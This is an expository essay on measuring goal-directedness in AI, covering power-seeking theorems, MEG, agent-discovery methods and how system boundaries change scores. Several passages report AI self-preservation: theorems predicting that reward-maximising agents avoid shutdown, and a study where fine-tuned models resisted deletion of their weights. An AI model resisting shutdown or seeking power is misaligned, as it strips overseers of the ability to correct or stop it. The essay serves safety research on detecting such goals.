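Kiefer's objection concerns agents that value variety for its own sake. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask whether agents with ordinary goals would keep their options open as a means to them. They define the power of a state s as

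POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and V* is the maximum discounted reward that an agent starting in s can collect under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s at the start, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. Power is the average ability to achieve many different goals. It depends on which reward functions one averages over, but not on what any particular agent is doing.

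Suppose that cell 5 of the corridor is a pit the agent cannot leave, representing shutdown. From any other cell, the agent can choose to end up in any of the five. If each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, its power outside the pit is 5/6, the expected value of the highest of five rewards. In the pit, its power is 1/2, the expected value of a single reward.

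The theorems rely on shuffling rewards, so the rewards do not need to be random. If any five different rewards are assigned to the cells in every possible order, the pit gets the highest reward in one fifth of the orders, so avoiding it is optimal in the other four fifths. Swapping the pit's reward with another cell's turns any reward function that favours ending up in the pit into one that does not. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one part of an environment contains a copy of the final options in another part, at least as many shuffles favour the larger part as the smaller. They conclude that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

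The theorems do not predict that an agent will be drawn to the middle of the original corridor. Every move there is reversible, so an agent loses almost nothing by visiting an end cell. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the power of neighbouring middle cells can differ by at most 0.01, and the difference disappears as γ approaches 1. Two-step path entropy, by contrast, favours cell 3 even when the agent has plenty of time to go anywhere.

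The results rest on strong assumptions, many of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and its policy is optimal. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize average reward. It is only a conjecture that agents that discount the future slightly would accumulate resources at others' expense. An appendix also describes an environment in which most reward functions make it optimal to go where power is lower. This can happen because power is an average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it.

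Counting every shuffle equally is harder to justify for a trained model, because developers do not pick goals by shuffling rewards and training may favour some goals over others. The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. If rewards were attached to sequences of actions instead, and an agent in the pit could still try to move left or right, the pit would offer as many sequences as any other cell, so shuffling would give no reason to avoid the pit.

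Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to a wide range of procedures that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, including any procedure based only on the expected utility of outcomes. This covers many imperfect agents. Applying the argument to trained models requires a further step, because *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Much of a goal detector's task would be to establish whether a trained model does this.

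### From goals to options, and back again

We can use the corridor with a pit to test the inference in both directions. The table shows the share of long episodes in which each controller stays out of the pit after starting in one of the other four cells. The script player starts in cell 1, as before.

| Controller | Episodes that avoid the pit |
|---|---|
| Random walker | 0% |
| Script player | 100% |
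| Fixed-goal seeker | 100% |
| Varying-goal seeker | 80% |

Having a goal predicts keeping options open fairly well here, because the varying-goal seeker enters the pit only when cell 5 is its goal. But a tester who treated entering the pit as proof that a system had no goal would be wrong in each of those episodes. Goals that require giving up options are not unusual either, since a developer may well want an agent to finish its task and shut itself down.

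The reverse inference is much weaker. The script player never falls into the pit, because its routine happens to keep it between cells 1 and 3. If all four controllers are equally likely beforehand, seeing one of them avoid the pit throughout a long episode raises the probability that it is a seeker from 50% to 64%. If the tester already knows that it is not the random walker, the same observation lowers the probability from 67% to 64%. Both the strength and the direction of the evidence depend on how often systems without goals keep their options open. The theorems provide no estimate of this, because they concern only systems that optimise something or choose between outcomes.

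For a language model agent, the comparison group would include agents that never shut themselves down because they have no shutdown command or because their instructions never mention one. Testers could give the agent a shutdown command and vary whether using it helps with the assigned task. An agent that shut itself down only when this helped would be treating its options as a means to completing the task. An agent that kept running in both cases might value its own continuation, but it might also be following a habit, like the script player. Testers could distinguish these two explanations by blocking the agent's usual way of continuing and seeing whether it found another.

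## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues designed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in 2024 specifically to measure goal-directedness. The measures described so far are not based on goals, and several of them rank a clock or a random walker above an agent that pursues a goal. MEG compares two predictions of a system's actions. The first is based on the assumption that the actions serve some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the second is a random guess. The more accurate the first prediction is compared with the second, the higher the score.

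### Goals as tools for prediction

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. The alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses when a system is better described by its goals and when by its mechanism. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description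 of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. On this view, a system can have a goal without planning.

### From a utility function to a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires first specifying what behaviour a utility function predicts. Because an agent can pursue a goal and still make mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could achieve, not only perfect optimisation. At each level, they choose the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence.

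They measure randomness by Brian Ziebart's causal entropy:

H = −average of Σ ln π(action | what the agent observes when it acts),

where the sum runs over all the agent's decisions. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats. In the corridor, the random walker has a causal entropy of 1.10 nats (1.58 bits) per move and the fixed-goal seeker has 0.

The chosen policies, one for each level of success, form the maximum entropy policy set. For a single decision they all have the form

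π_β(a | s) = e^(β·U(s,a)) / Σ e^(β·U(s,a′)),

where U(s,a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β expresses how rational the agent is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The MEG of the actual policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(action | observation) − ln (1 / number of actions)],

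with the average taken over what π actually does.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

1. The model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).
2. It predicts best when this probability is 0.8, which makes β equal to ln 2.
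3. Its average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. A random guess has a log-probability of ln ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always takes the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 nats, the same as one that goes to it with probability 0.8, because the rationality parameter β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues justify this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, but they also offer a version that gives worse-than-random policies a negative score.

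The score of 0.19 doesn't show whether the first mouse is weakly motivated to reach the cheese or has a poor sense of smell. Suppose the mouse smells the cheese in the wrong place one time in five and always goes where it smells the cheese. It scores 0.19 if the investigator records only where the cheese is, but 0.69 if they record where the mouse smells it.

### What the theorems establish

Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding one, doesn't change which outcomes an agent prefers, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that it doesn't change MEG either. Earlier methods lacked this property. If β is fixed at 1, the log-probability of the perfect mouse's moves is −0.13 when cheese is worth 1 and −0.018 when it is worth 2, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the investigator changed the units.

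MEG is never negative, and its upper limit is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of actions. A policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The limit grows with the number of decisions, so longer tasks can produce higher scores, and a threshold would have to be set per decision.

MEG is 0 for any utility function that the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, challenge the measure with such cases. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that random behaviour is then indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. This is true, but 0 is a sensible score in both cases. When every policy achieves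 the same utility, the most random one is uniform, so MEG is 0 whatever the mouse does. This score means that the maze provides no evidence about what the mouse wants.

The last theorem concerns intermediate goals. Suppose an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome T only through some earlier variables S. Then the agent's MEG with respect to S is at least as high as its MEG with respect to T. The proof sets the utility of each value of S to the expected utility of T given that value. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether utility is defined over S or T, so any prediction based on T can also be made using S.

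This makes detection easier, because an agent with plans for next week must already seem goal-directed about tomorrow. It also means a high score for tomorrow's outcome doesn't show whether the agent values that outcome for its own sake.

### The two algorithms

When the utility function is known, the algorithm alternates between two steps.

1. For the current β, work backwards from the last decision to find the model policy. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the value of the situation it leads to, which is a softened maximum, (1/β) ln Σ e^(β·value), over the next actions. This procedure is called soft value iteration.
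2. Compare the average utility of the actual policy with that of the model. If the actual policy does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower it.

Predictive accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so the procedure finds the best β, or approaches it if the best β is infinite.

Because of the second step, the actual policy enters the calculation only through its average utility. Any two policies with the same average utility in a given environment therefore have the same known-utility MEG, however differently they behave. MacDermott and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. For a known goal, MEG rescales performance to account for how hard it would be to do as well by chance. It does not separate unwillingness from inability, which Everitt and colleagues later tried to do by dividing performance by capability.

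When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. The second algorithm represents the utility function as a neural network and adjusts the network's weights together with β. The search may now stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG.

### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

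One experiment replaced some of a good policy's moves with random ones. The other used optimal policies but enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs.

| Policy | MEG, known utility (nats) | MEG, unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
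| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the moves become more random, as they should. But the known-utility score is already down to 2.4 when only one move in ten is random, probably because a random step beside a cliff risks a large penalty. A policy could earn the same low average reward while acting much more randomly in places where mistakes lose little reward, and the model uses that policy for its prediction. An agent that pursues the goal but sometimes makes mistakes therefore gets a very low score.

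Enlarging the goal generally lowers the known-utility score, although the score rises slightly from three squares to four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares therefore predicts the policy better than the true reward does, and the algorithm recovers a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for. Rajcic and Søgaard regard this as a general problem, since a mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants cheese, this piece of cheese or cheese right now.

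For the one-square goal, the unknown-utility score (34.3 ± 2.6) is lower than the known-utility score. It should be at least as high, because it is the maximum over a class of utility functions that includes the known one. The search therefore probably missed the best function, even though the world has only 40 squares.

Apart from added noise, every policy in the experiments was optimal for some reward. None followed a routine, so the CliffWorld results cannot show how MEG scores systems that are predictable but have no goal.

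### The corridor's scores

The corridor can, with utility defined as minus the distance from cell 3 after each move and each move treated as a separate decision. The table gives long-run scores from watching the agent, and scores for the next action after an experimenter moves it to a random cell. The table also includes the earlier broken machine in cell 3, which issues only "stay".

| Controller | MEG in bits per decision, watching only | MEG in bits per decision, after moving the agent |
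|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 0 | 0 |
| Script player | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fixed-goal seeker | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Varying-goal seeker, goal not recorded | 0 | 0.19 |
| Varying-goal seeker, goal recorded | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| Broken machine in cell 3 | 1.58 | 0 |

The fixed-goal seeker scores the maximum, log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, because every cell has a single best action and the seeker always takes it. This is a clear advantage over effective empowerment and transfer entropy, which are both 0 for a resting seeker. However, the broken machine scores just as high until an experimenter moves it.

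The varying-goal seeker scores little or nothing when the utility function refers to cell 3, because that cell is the seeker's goal in only a fifth of episodes. If the investigator records the goal and measures utility by the distance from it, the score rises to 1.18 bits. The score stays below the maximum because a seeker in an end cell would do just as well by pushing against the wall as by staying put. MacDermott and colleagues similarly note that the goal-directedness of agents that take instructions shows fully only if the instruction is among the variables.

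However, recording more variables can also raise the script player's score. Suppose the investigator records the player's clock and lets the utility depend on the tick. A utility function that rewards being in cell 2 after the first tick, cell 3 after the second, and so on then predicts every move, and the script player scores 1.58 bits. Moving the player to random cells lowers the score only to 1.38 bits, because a utility function that favors cells further right on two ticks and further left on the other two still predicts most of its moves. MEG therefore distinguishes a fixed routine from goal-directed behavior only if the investigator rules out utility functions like these.

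A reflex can also score as high as a planner. The fixed-goal seeker needs only the rule "go right below cell 3, go left above it, otherwise stay", which is as simple as a thermostat's. A controller that simulated every route before each step would make the same moves and get the same 1.58 bits. The equal scores follow from Dennett's view and are not a mistake in the formula. A safety tester would still want to know whether a model was a reflex or a planner, because a planner may find a new route to its goal when someone blocks the old one.

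### Limits on trained models

Choosing the variables is the hardest part of applying MEG to language models. If the class of utility functions is flexible enough, every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions, because some function rewards exactly what the policy does. Suppose a model always picks its most probable token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the utility may depend on both the prompt and the answer. The model then scores 16.6 bits per token whether it is reciting a poem or planning an escape. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we would learn little from computing a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

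The utility function should therefore refer to consequences outside the text, such as which files exist or whether a payment went through. The investigator does not have to guess the model's exact goal, but still has to guess which variables it concerns. If the investigator leaves out the relevant one, the score may be misleadingly low.

MEG also requires access to the environment. A tester can use records of the agent's actions in place of its policy, but computing the model policies requires knowing what other actions would have led to. An outside tester with only logs therefore could not compute MEG. Soft value iteration also takes too much computation in large environments, because the exact method assigns a value to every action in every situation. This is easy for a grid of 40 squares but impossible for the web. Sampling could replace the exact calculation, but it would give only an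 approximate lower bound.

The score depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may then lead to different situations and get very different scores. A goal may also predict behaviour well during testing only because it coincides with the system's real goal there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring behaviour under interventions might expose such spurious goals, but leave this for future work.

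"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also suggests applying MEG to neural networks, using utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input. Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for a large model. One obstacle is that hidden states near the output largely determine the next action, so an unrestricted utility function over them would again fit almost any behaviour.

Later studies of language models have used simpler comparisons. Arghal and colleagues measured how often a model's moves through a grid were optimal, and how far its action frequencies were from those of an optimal policy. The model did worse on grids that were larger or had more obstacles, and its behaviour was less stable far from the goal. These measures are much easier to obtain than MEG, but they require a known goal, and they fall when a model is bad at mazes, even if it is pursuing that goal.

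### Agents or devices

MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues compare it with a more serious rival, that the system is a "device" reacting mechanically to its inputs. They give both hypotheses equal odds beforehand and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over many possible devices.

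In the experiments, a triangle moved through a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move based on the square in front of it and its last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rule tables. An agent took a shortest route to one of the balloons, making errors at some rate. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path under the device and agent hypotheses, and the hypothesis with the lower number predicts the path better.

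| Behaviour | As a device (nats) | As an agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changing to another balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results match intuition, even for wall-following, which an observer might describe as a goal. The switching path is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change along the way. With a single fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis.

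The answer depends on which goals and devices the investigator considers. Suppose that each device in the corridor is a table of action probabilities for each cell, with every set of probabilities equally likely, and that each agent seeks one of the five cells with an unknown error rate. The broken machine in cell 3 then has a 55% probability of being an agent after 10 steps and 91% after 100, because the hypothesis that it seeks cell 3 has only one error rate to fit, while a table has two free numbers per cell. If the devices also included a machine that always stays put, with a reasonable prior probability, the conclusion would be reversed.

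Orseau and colleagues also consider including every possible computer program among the devices, treating shorter programs as more likely. But a program can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. The evidence cannot favour the agent hypothesis by more than that, however long the record is. They suggest penalising slow programs to weaken this effect.

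### Comparing ways of producing a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute for large models. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from different sampling procedures. One draws a policy at random. Another draws a random reward for every state or transition and then finds a nearly optimal policy. A third does the same but gives significant reward to only a few of them, which should favour policies that look far ahead. Goal-directedness is a ratio such as

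G(π) = P(π | random reward, then optimise) / P(π | random policy).

The corridor has 3⁵ = 243 deterministic rules from cells to actions, so a random draw produces the fixed-goal seeker's rule with probability 1/243. If each cell gets a random reward and the agent is very far-sighted, cell 3 is the best destination with probability 1/5. G is therefore (1/5)/(1/243) = 48.6. A rule that shuffles the seeker's actions among the cells is usually not optimal for any reward and so scores 0, although the mutual information between its cells and actions can be as high as the seeker's.

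Larger worlds have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which procedure produced a policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to the more goal-directed procedure, then G = p / (1 − p).

Xu and Rivera began with 10,000 small random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful sign of an optimised policy was that it rarely stayed in the same state, followed by the number of states it could reach next. They connect these features with power-seeking, but agents that rest at their goal, including the fixed-goal seeker, lack the first feature. The classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from those for dense rewards.

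They next trained policies for a simulated taxi. A classifier could separate sparse from dense rewards, but it failed a check on what it had learned. Its ratings barely changed when they altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

The language-model experiment used the same ratio of sparse to dense. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned three versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, computing the training loss on every token, on ten random tokens or on one random token. A classifier trained on the models' activations for one set of problems ranked the three versions correctly on another set. Sparse training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but this is weak evidence about goals because a loss on one random token doesn't reward the model for distant consequences. Xu and Rivera also warn that the classifier may be detecting quirks of the fine-tuning process.

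Rajcic and Søgaard object that networks can realise the same goal in many ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This result doesn't directly apply to Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier, which used activations rather than weights and was meant to recognise a kind of training rather than a particular goal.

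### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

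In their example, another mouse can go left or right on ice. It goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time.

1. Change one rule of the world at a time, such as how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually lies, and let the mouse learn about the change. If its policy changes, the mouse is responding to that rule.
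2. Cut the link between the mouse's action and its effects. If the policy then stops responding, the mouse had been adapting for the sake of those effects, and its action counts as a decision.
3. Cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. The mouse stops caring about the ice but still responds to where the cheese is when its actions can affect whether it gets any. Position was therefore a means, and cheese the goal.

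Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only if every agent responds optimally to every change and the experimenter can alter every relevant rule. MacDermott and colleagues add that the result depends on which variables the experimenter labels as rules, and that it is a yes or no answer rather than a matter of degree.

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and the process that created it do together count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Likewise, most policies trained by reinforcement learning stop changing once training ends, so they count as agents only when considered together with their training process. Testing only the finished policy could therefore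 miss a harmful goal that training had turned into fixed behavior.

The corridor example shows what this test adds to MEG. Suppose an experimenter swaps the left and right controls, lets the controllers learn of the swap, and then moves them to random cells. A planner whose goal is cell 3 switches its commands and still scores 1.58 bits. The reflex, which made the same moves as the planner before the swap, now moves away from cell 3 unless it starts there. Its score drops to 0.33 bits and is negative in the signed version of MEG.

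The experimenter could describe the change to a language model agent in its prompt, so the agent's frozen weights are less of an obstacle to adapting than a thermostat's wiring is. If the agent didn't adapt, it might have no goal that the change affected, or it might have failed to work out what the change meant.

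## How the choice of boundary, variables and observer changes the score

Kenton and colleagues' thermostat is not an agent by itself, but it counts as one when considered together with the people who designed it. The verdict depends on where the investigator sets the system's boundary. Every other measure also requires someone to set this boundary and choose which variables to record and how often.

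The script player's score depends on where the investigator draws the boundary. So far the controller has included the clock, which gives a self-determination score (A*) of 2 bits. If the investigator counts the clock as part of the surroundings instead, the controller is only a fixed rule that turns ticks into moves. That rule has no changing state, so A* falls to 0, even though the script player makes exactly the same moves. The varying-goal seeker's A* likewise drops from 2.32 bits to 0 if the investigator counts its stored goal as an instruction from outside.

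An investigator might also include the agent's position in the system, much as a biologist includes an animal's body.

| A* in bits | Memory only | Position only | Memory and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Script player | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed-goal seeker, at its goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying-goal seeker, at its goal | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The script player scores 2 bits higher than the random walker if the system is the memory, but they score the same if the system is the position. The choice of variables and timescale matters just as much. In the next table, the system is still the position, and only the way the investigator records it changes. The three regions are cells 1 and 2, cell 3, and cells 4 and 5.

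| A* of position in bits | Script player | Random walker |
|---|---|---|
| Five cells, every step | 1 | 1.00 |
| Five cells, every second step | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Three regions, every step | 0.12 | 0.68 |

Recording every second step gives the script player the higher score, because its routine repeats and the walker's position becomes harder to predict. Merging cells gives the walker the higher score, because the script player's regular pacing between cells 1 and 2 disappears from the record. A detector based on A* would therefore rank the two systems differently depending on how the observer records them, even if the systems themselves don't change.

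### Where a language model agent ends

The system under test could be the model's weights, one context window (the text the model can read at one time), the model with its tools and memory, or a group of copies. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, separates the weights from the scaffold, the fixed code around them, including the system prompt and the code that passes on tool calls and extracts an answer. The table compares two boundaries, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

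| | Weights alone | Model with scaffold and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The next token | A tool call or message that leaves the scaffold |
| State | The weights, which do not change in use | The context window and stored memory |
| Environment | The text in the window and everything beyond it | Users, websites and other programs |
| A* | 0 | Up to the entropy of all the stored text |
| One-step empowerment with no tools and no user | 16.6 bits | 0 bits |

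With the first boundary, each token the model writes becomes part of what it senses next. The model can therefore choose what it will sense, and its empowerment is log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits per token even if nobody reads the text. With the second boundary, the text never leaves the system, so empowerment is 0 until somebody connects a tool or replies.

A* changes in the opposite direction. The weights have no entropy, but a context window keeps its text and adds to it, so its next state contains all the information in the present one. An agent could raise its A* by pasting long web pages into its memory.

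Transfer entropy also depends on the boundary. If an agent writes a plan in its notes and follows it an hour later, the notes are an outside influence when the system is only the weights, but part of the system's state when the boundary includes them. MEG depends on the boundary as well as on its target variables. A 20-token command counts as 20 decisions when the system is the weights, with a maximum score of 332 bits. When the system is a scaffolded agent that chooses among eight tools, the same command counts as one decision, with a maximum of 3 bits.

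A boundary that includes memory has to specify which memory. *Position* (2025), which argues that language model agents lack stable identities, points out that several agents can share one model but use different or overlapping memory stores, and that one agent can switch between stores during a task. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that stored information cannot affect the next action unless the scaffold retrieves it into the context window. A stored goal could therefore contribute to A* for weeks without affecting any of the agent's actions.

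Changing the scaffold changes the system's behaviour, not just where the boundary is drawn. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents working with very long contexts, found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's agent framework than on its own. The framework encouraged it to create subagents, but it sometimes failed to give them the tools they needed. A score for a model on its own may therefore not apply to the product that contains it.

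Testing a system's parts separately can also miss a goal of the whole system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) analyses a common learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic learns to predict rewards accurately, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither has the reward itself as its objective, but the paper proves that the pair, described as a single agent, maximises it. A group of language model agents might likewise pursue a goal that no member pursues alone.

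Training can even change which boundary matters to a model's choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to. Separate versions learned to identify with their weights, their running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Although the training text expressed no wishes or values, versions that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete every copy of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. But they approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical deployment would take over, and in only 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model. The models were choosing between written options rather than acting, but a tester who threatened one running copy and met no resistance could wrongly conclude that such a model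 had no interest in its own survival.

### Letting information theory draw the line

Krakauer and colleagues hoped to discover boundaries instead of assuming them. They imagined visitors to another planet trying to identify its living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They proposed that an individual carries information about itself from the past into the future.

1. Record many variables over time.
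2. Assign some of them to a candidate system and the rest to its environment.
3. Calculate the system's autonomy (A*, or the version that takes the environment as known) and the information flow from the environment into the system.
4. Move another variable from the environment into the system and recalculate.
5. Keep the variable if autonomy rises and the information flow falls. If autonomy does not rise, the variable was unnecessary.

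Krakauer and colleagues derive a formula for step 4. If S is the system, D is the added variable, and a prime marks the next time step, then

new A* = old A* + I(D′; S | S′) + I(S′, D′; D | S).

If the investigator starts with the script player's position and adds its clock, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits, and the information flow from outside falls from 0.5 bits to 0, so the clock belongs in the system. If the investigator starts with the clock instead, adding the position leaves A* at 2 bits, so the position stays out. The investigator can therefore draw two different boundaries around the same controller, depending on which variable comes first.

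Describing the random walker by its current action as well as its position raises A* from 1.00 to 2.32 bits and removes the information flow, because position and action together determine the next position. The walker then scores higher than the script player.

A more general problem is that neither version of autonomy can fall as the system grows. If the investigator includes the entire environment in the system, autonomy reaches its maximum and no information flows in, because nothing is left outside. Krakauer and colleagues accept in their 2020 paper that their measures cannot fix a precise boundary without some penalty for size, but they do not specify the penalty. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* states the rule more strictly, requiring that any addition make the system's prediction of itself worse, a condition that raw A* can never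 meet.

There are also many possible boundaries to search. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. Adding variables one at a time is faster than checking every division, but it can miss variables that improve prediction only in combination, like the two inputs of an exclusive-or.

Krakauer and colleagues also leave open which variables and timescale to start from, and which kind of individual to look for. Maximising A* favours what they call organisms, which carry much of the information they need, while maximising the other version favours colonies, which depend on continual interaction with their surroundings. The boundary may also change over time. In *Community First Theory*'s experiment on single-celled organisms, 97% of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings early on, but by the middle phase 27% had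 become effectively self-determined, and some coupling later returned. The boundary around an AI agent might likewise need to change as the agent starts and stops subagents during a task.

### Information that a system needs in order to persist

Much of the information a system has about its surroundings may not help it to go on existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose counting only the part that does, which they call semantic information. They measure existence with a "viability function", usually the negative of the entropy of the system's state. Entropy is lower for a living bird, which stays within a small range of states, than for a dead one, which can decay into any of a vast number.

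Their test is to scramble the correlations between systems and surroundings and see what happens. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks last just as long. Hurricanes moved to other warm seas also carry on much as before, at least for the next hour. But birds that have hidden food and then find themselves in a different forest are more likely to die within the year. The value of the information is

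viability after time τ with correlations intact − viability after time τ with correlations scrambled.

The value can be negative. A bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better without the information.

To find out which bits affect viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only some of them by merging states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them. They look for the merger that destroys the most information without changing viability. The information that remains is the semantic information.

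Their main example closely resembles the varying-goal seeker. An agent starts in the middle of five locations, knows which one contains food, and dies if it does not eat in time. It has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat anything within one step, so it does not need to distinguish between the three middle locations. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, or 1.37 bits, so the remaining 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

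If the system is the controller's memory, all four controllers score 0 in the corridor, because none of them needs to find anything to survive. Scrambling the match between memory and position does not stop the clock or erase the stored goal. Semantic information therefore does not detect any goal unrelated to persistence.

Language model agents are an awkward case because other people keep them running, so the score depends on the owners' decisions as much as on the agent. If a company runs an agent whatever it does, scrambling the agent's information about the world will not get it shut down. If the company shuts down agents that perform badly, any information that improves performance counts as semantic. The same is true of a weather program that its owners keep only while its forecasts are accurate.

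Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, boundary, timescale and starting conditions. They defend viability as less arbitrary than other goals because almost any long-term goal requires an agent to continue existing. They also suggest searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximise semantic information, to find agents automatically, but leave this for future work.

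*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a self-maintaining system, unlike a machine whose designer assigns its goal, sets its own standard of success, because it fails if it ceases to exist. This may explain why organisms seem to have goals of their own, but it is little reassurance about AI, because a model could pursue a harmful goal without having to maintain itself.

### Three arguments that agency depends on the observer

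*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that an observer sees a goal only by drawing a boundary that leaves out the information about where the system started. A system that reaches a goal from many different starting points ends up in few states, so its entropy falls. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so the information about its starting point must still exist somewhere outside the system.

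Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only to the left. Considered by itself, the gas appears to have the goal of shrinking into the left-hand chamber. But the demon's memory records where each molecule came from, so the entropy of gas and demon together stays the same, and the combined system no longer appears to have that goal.

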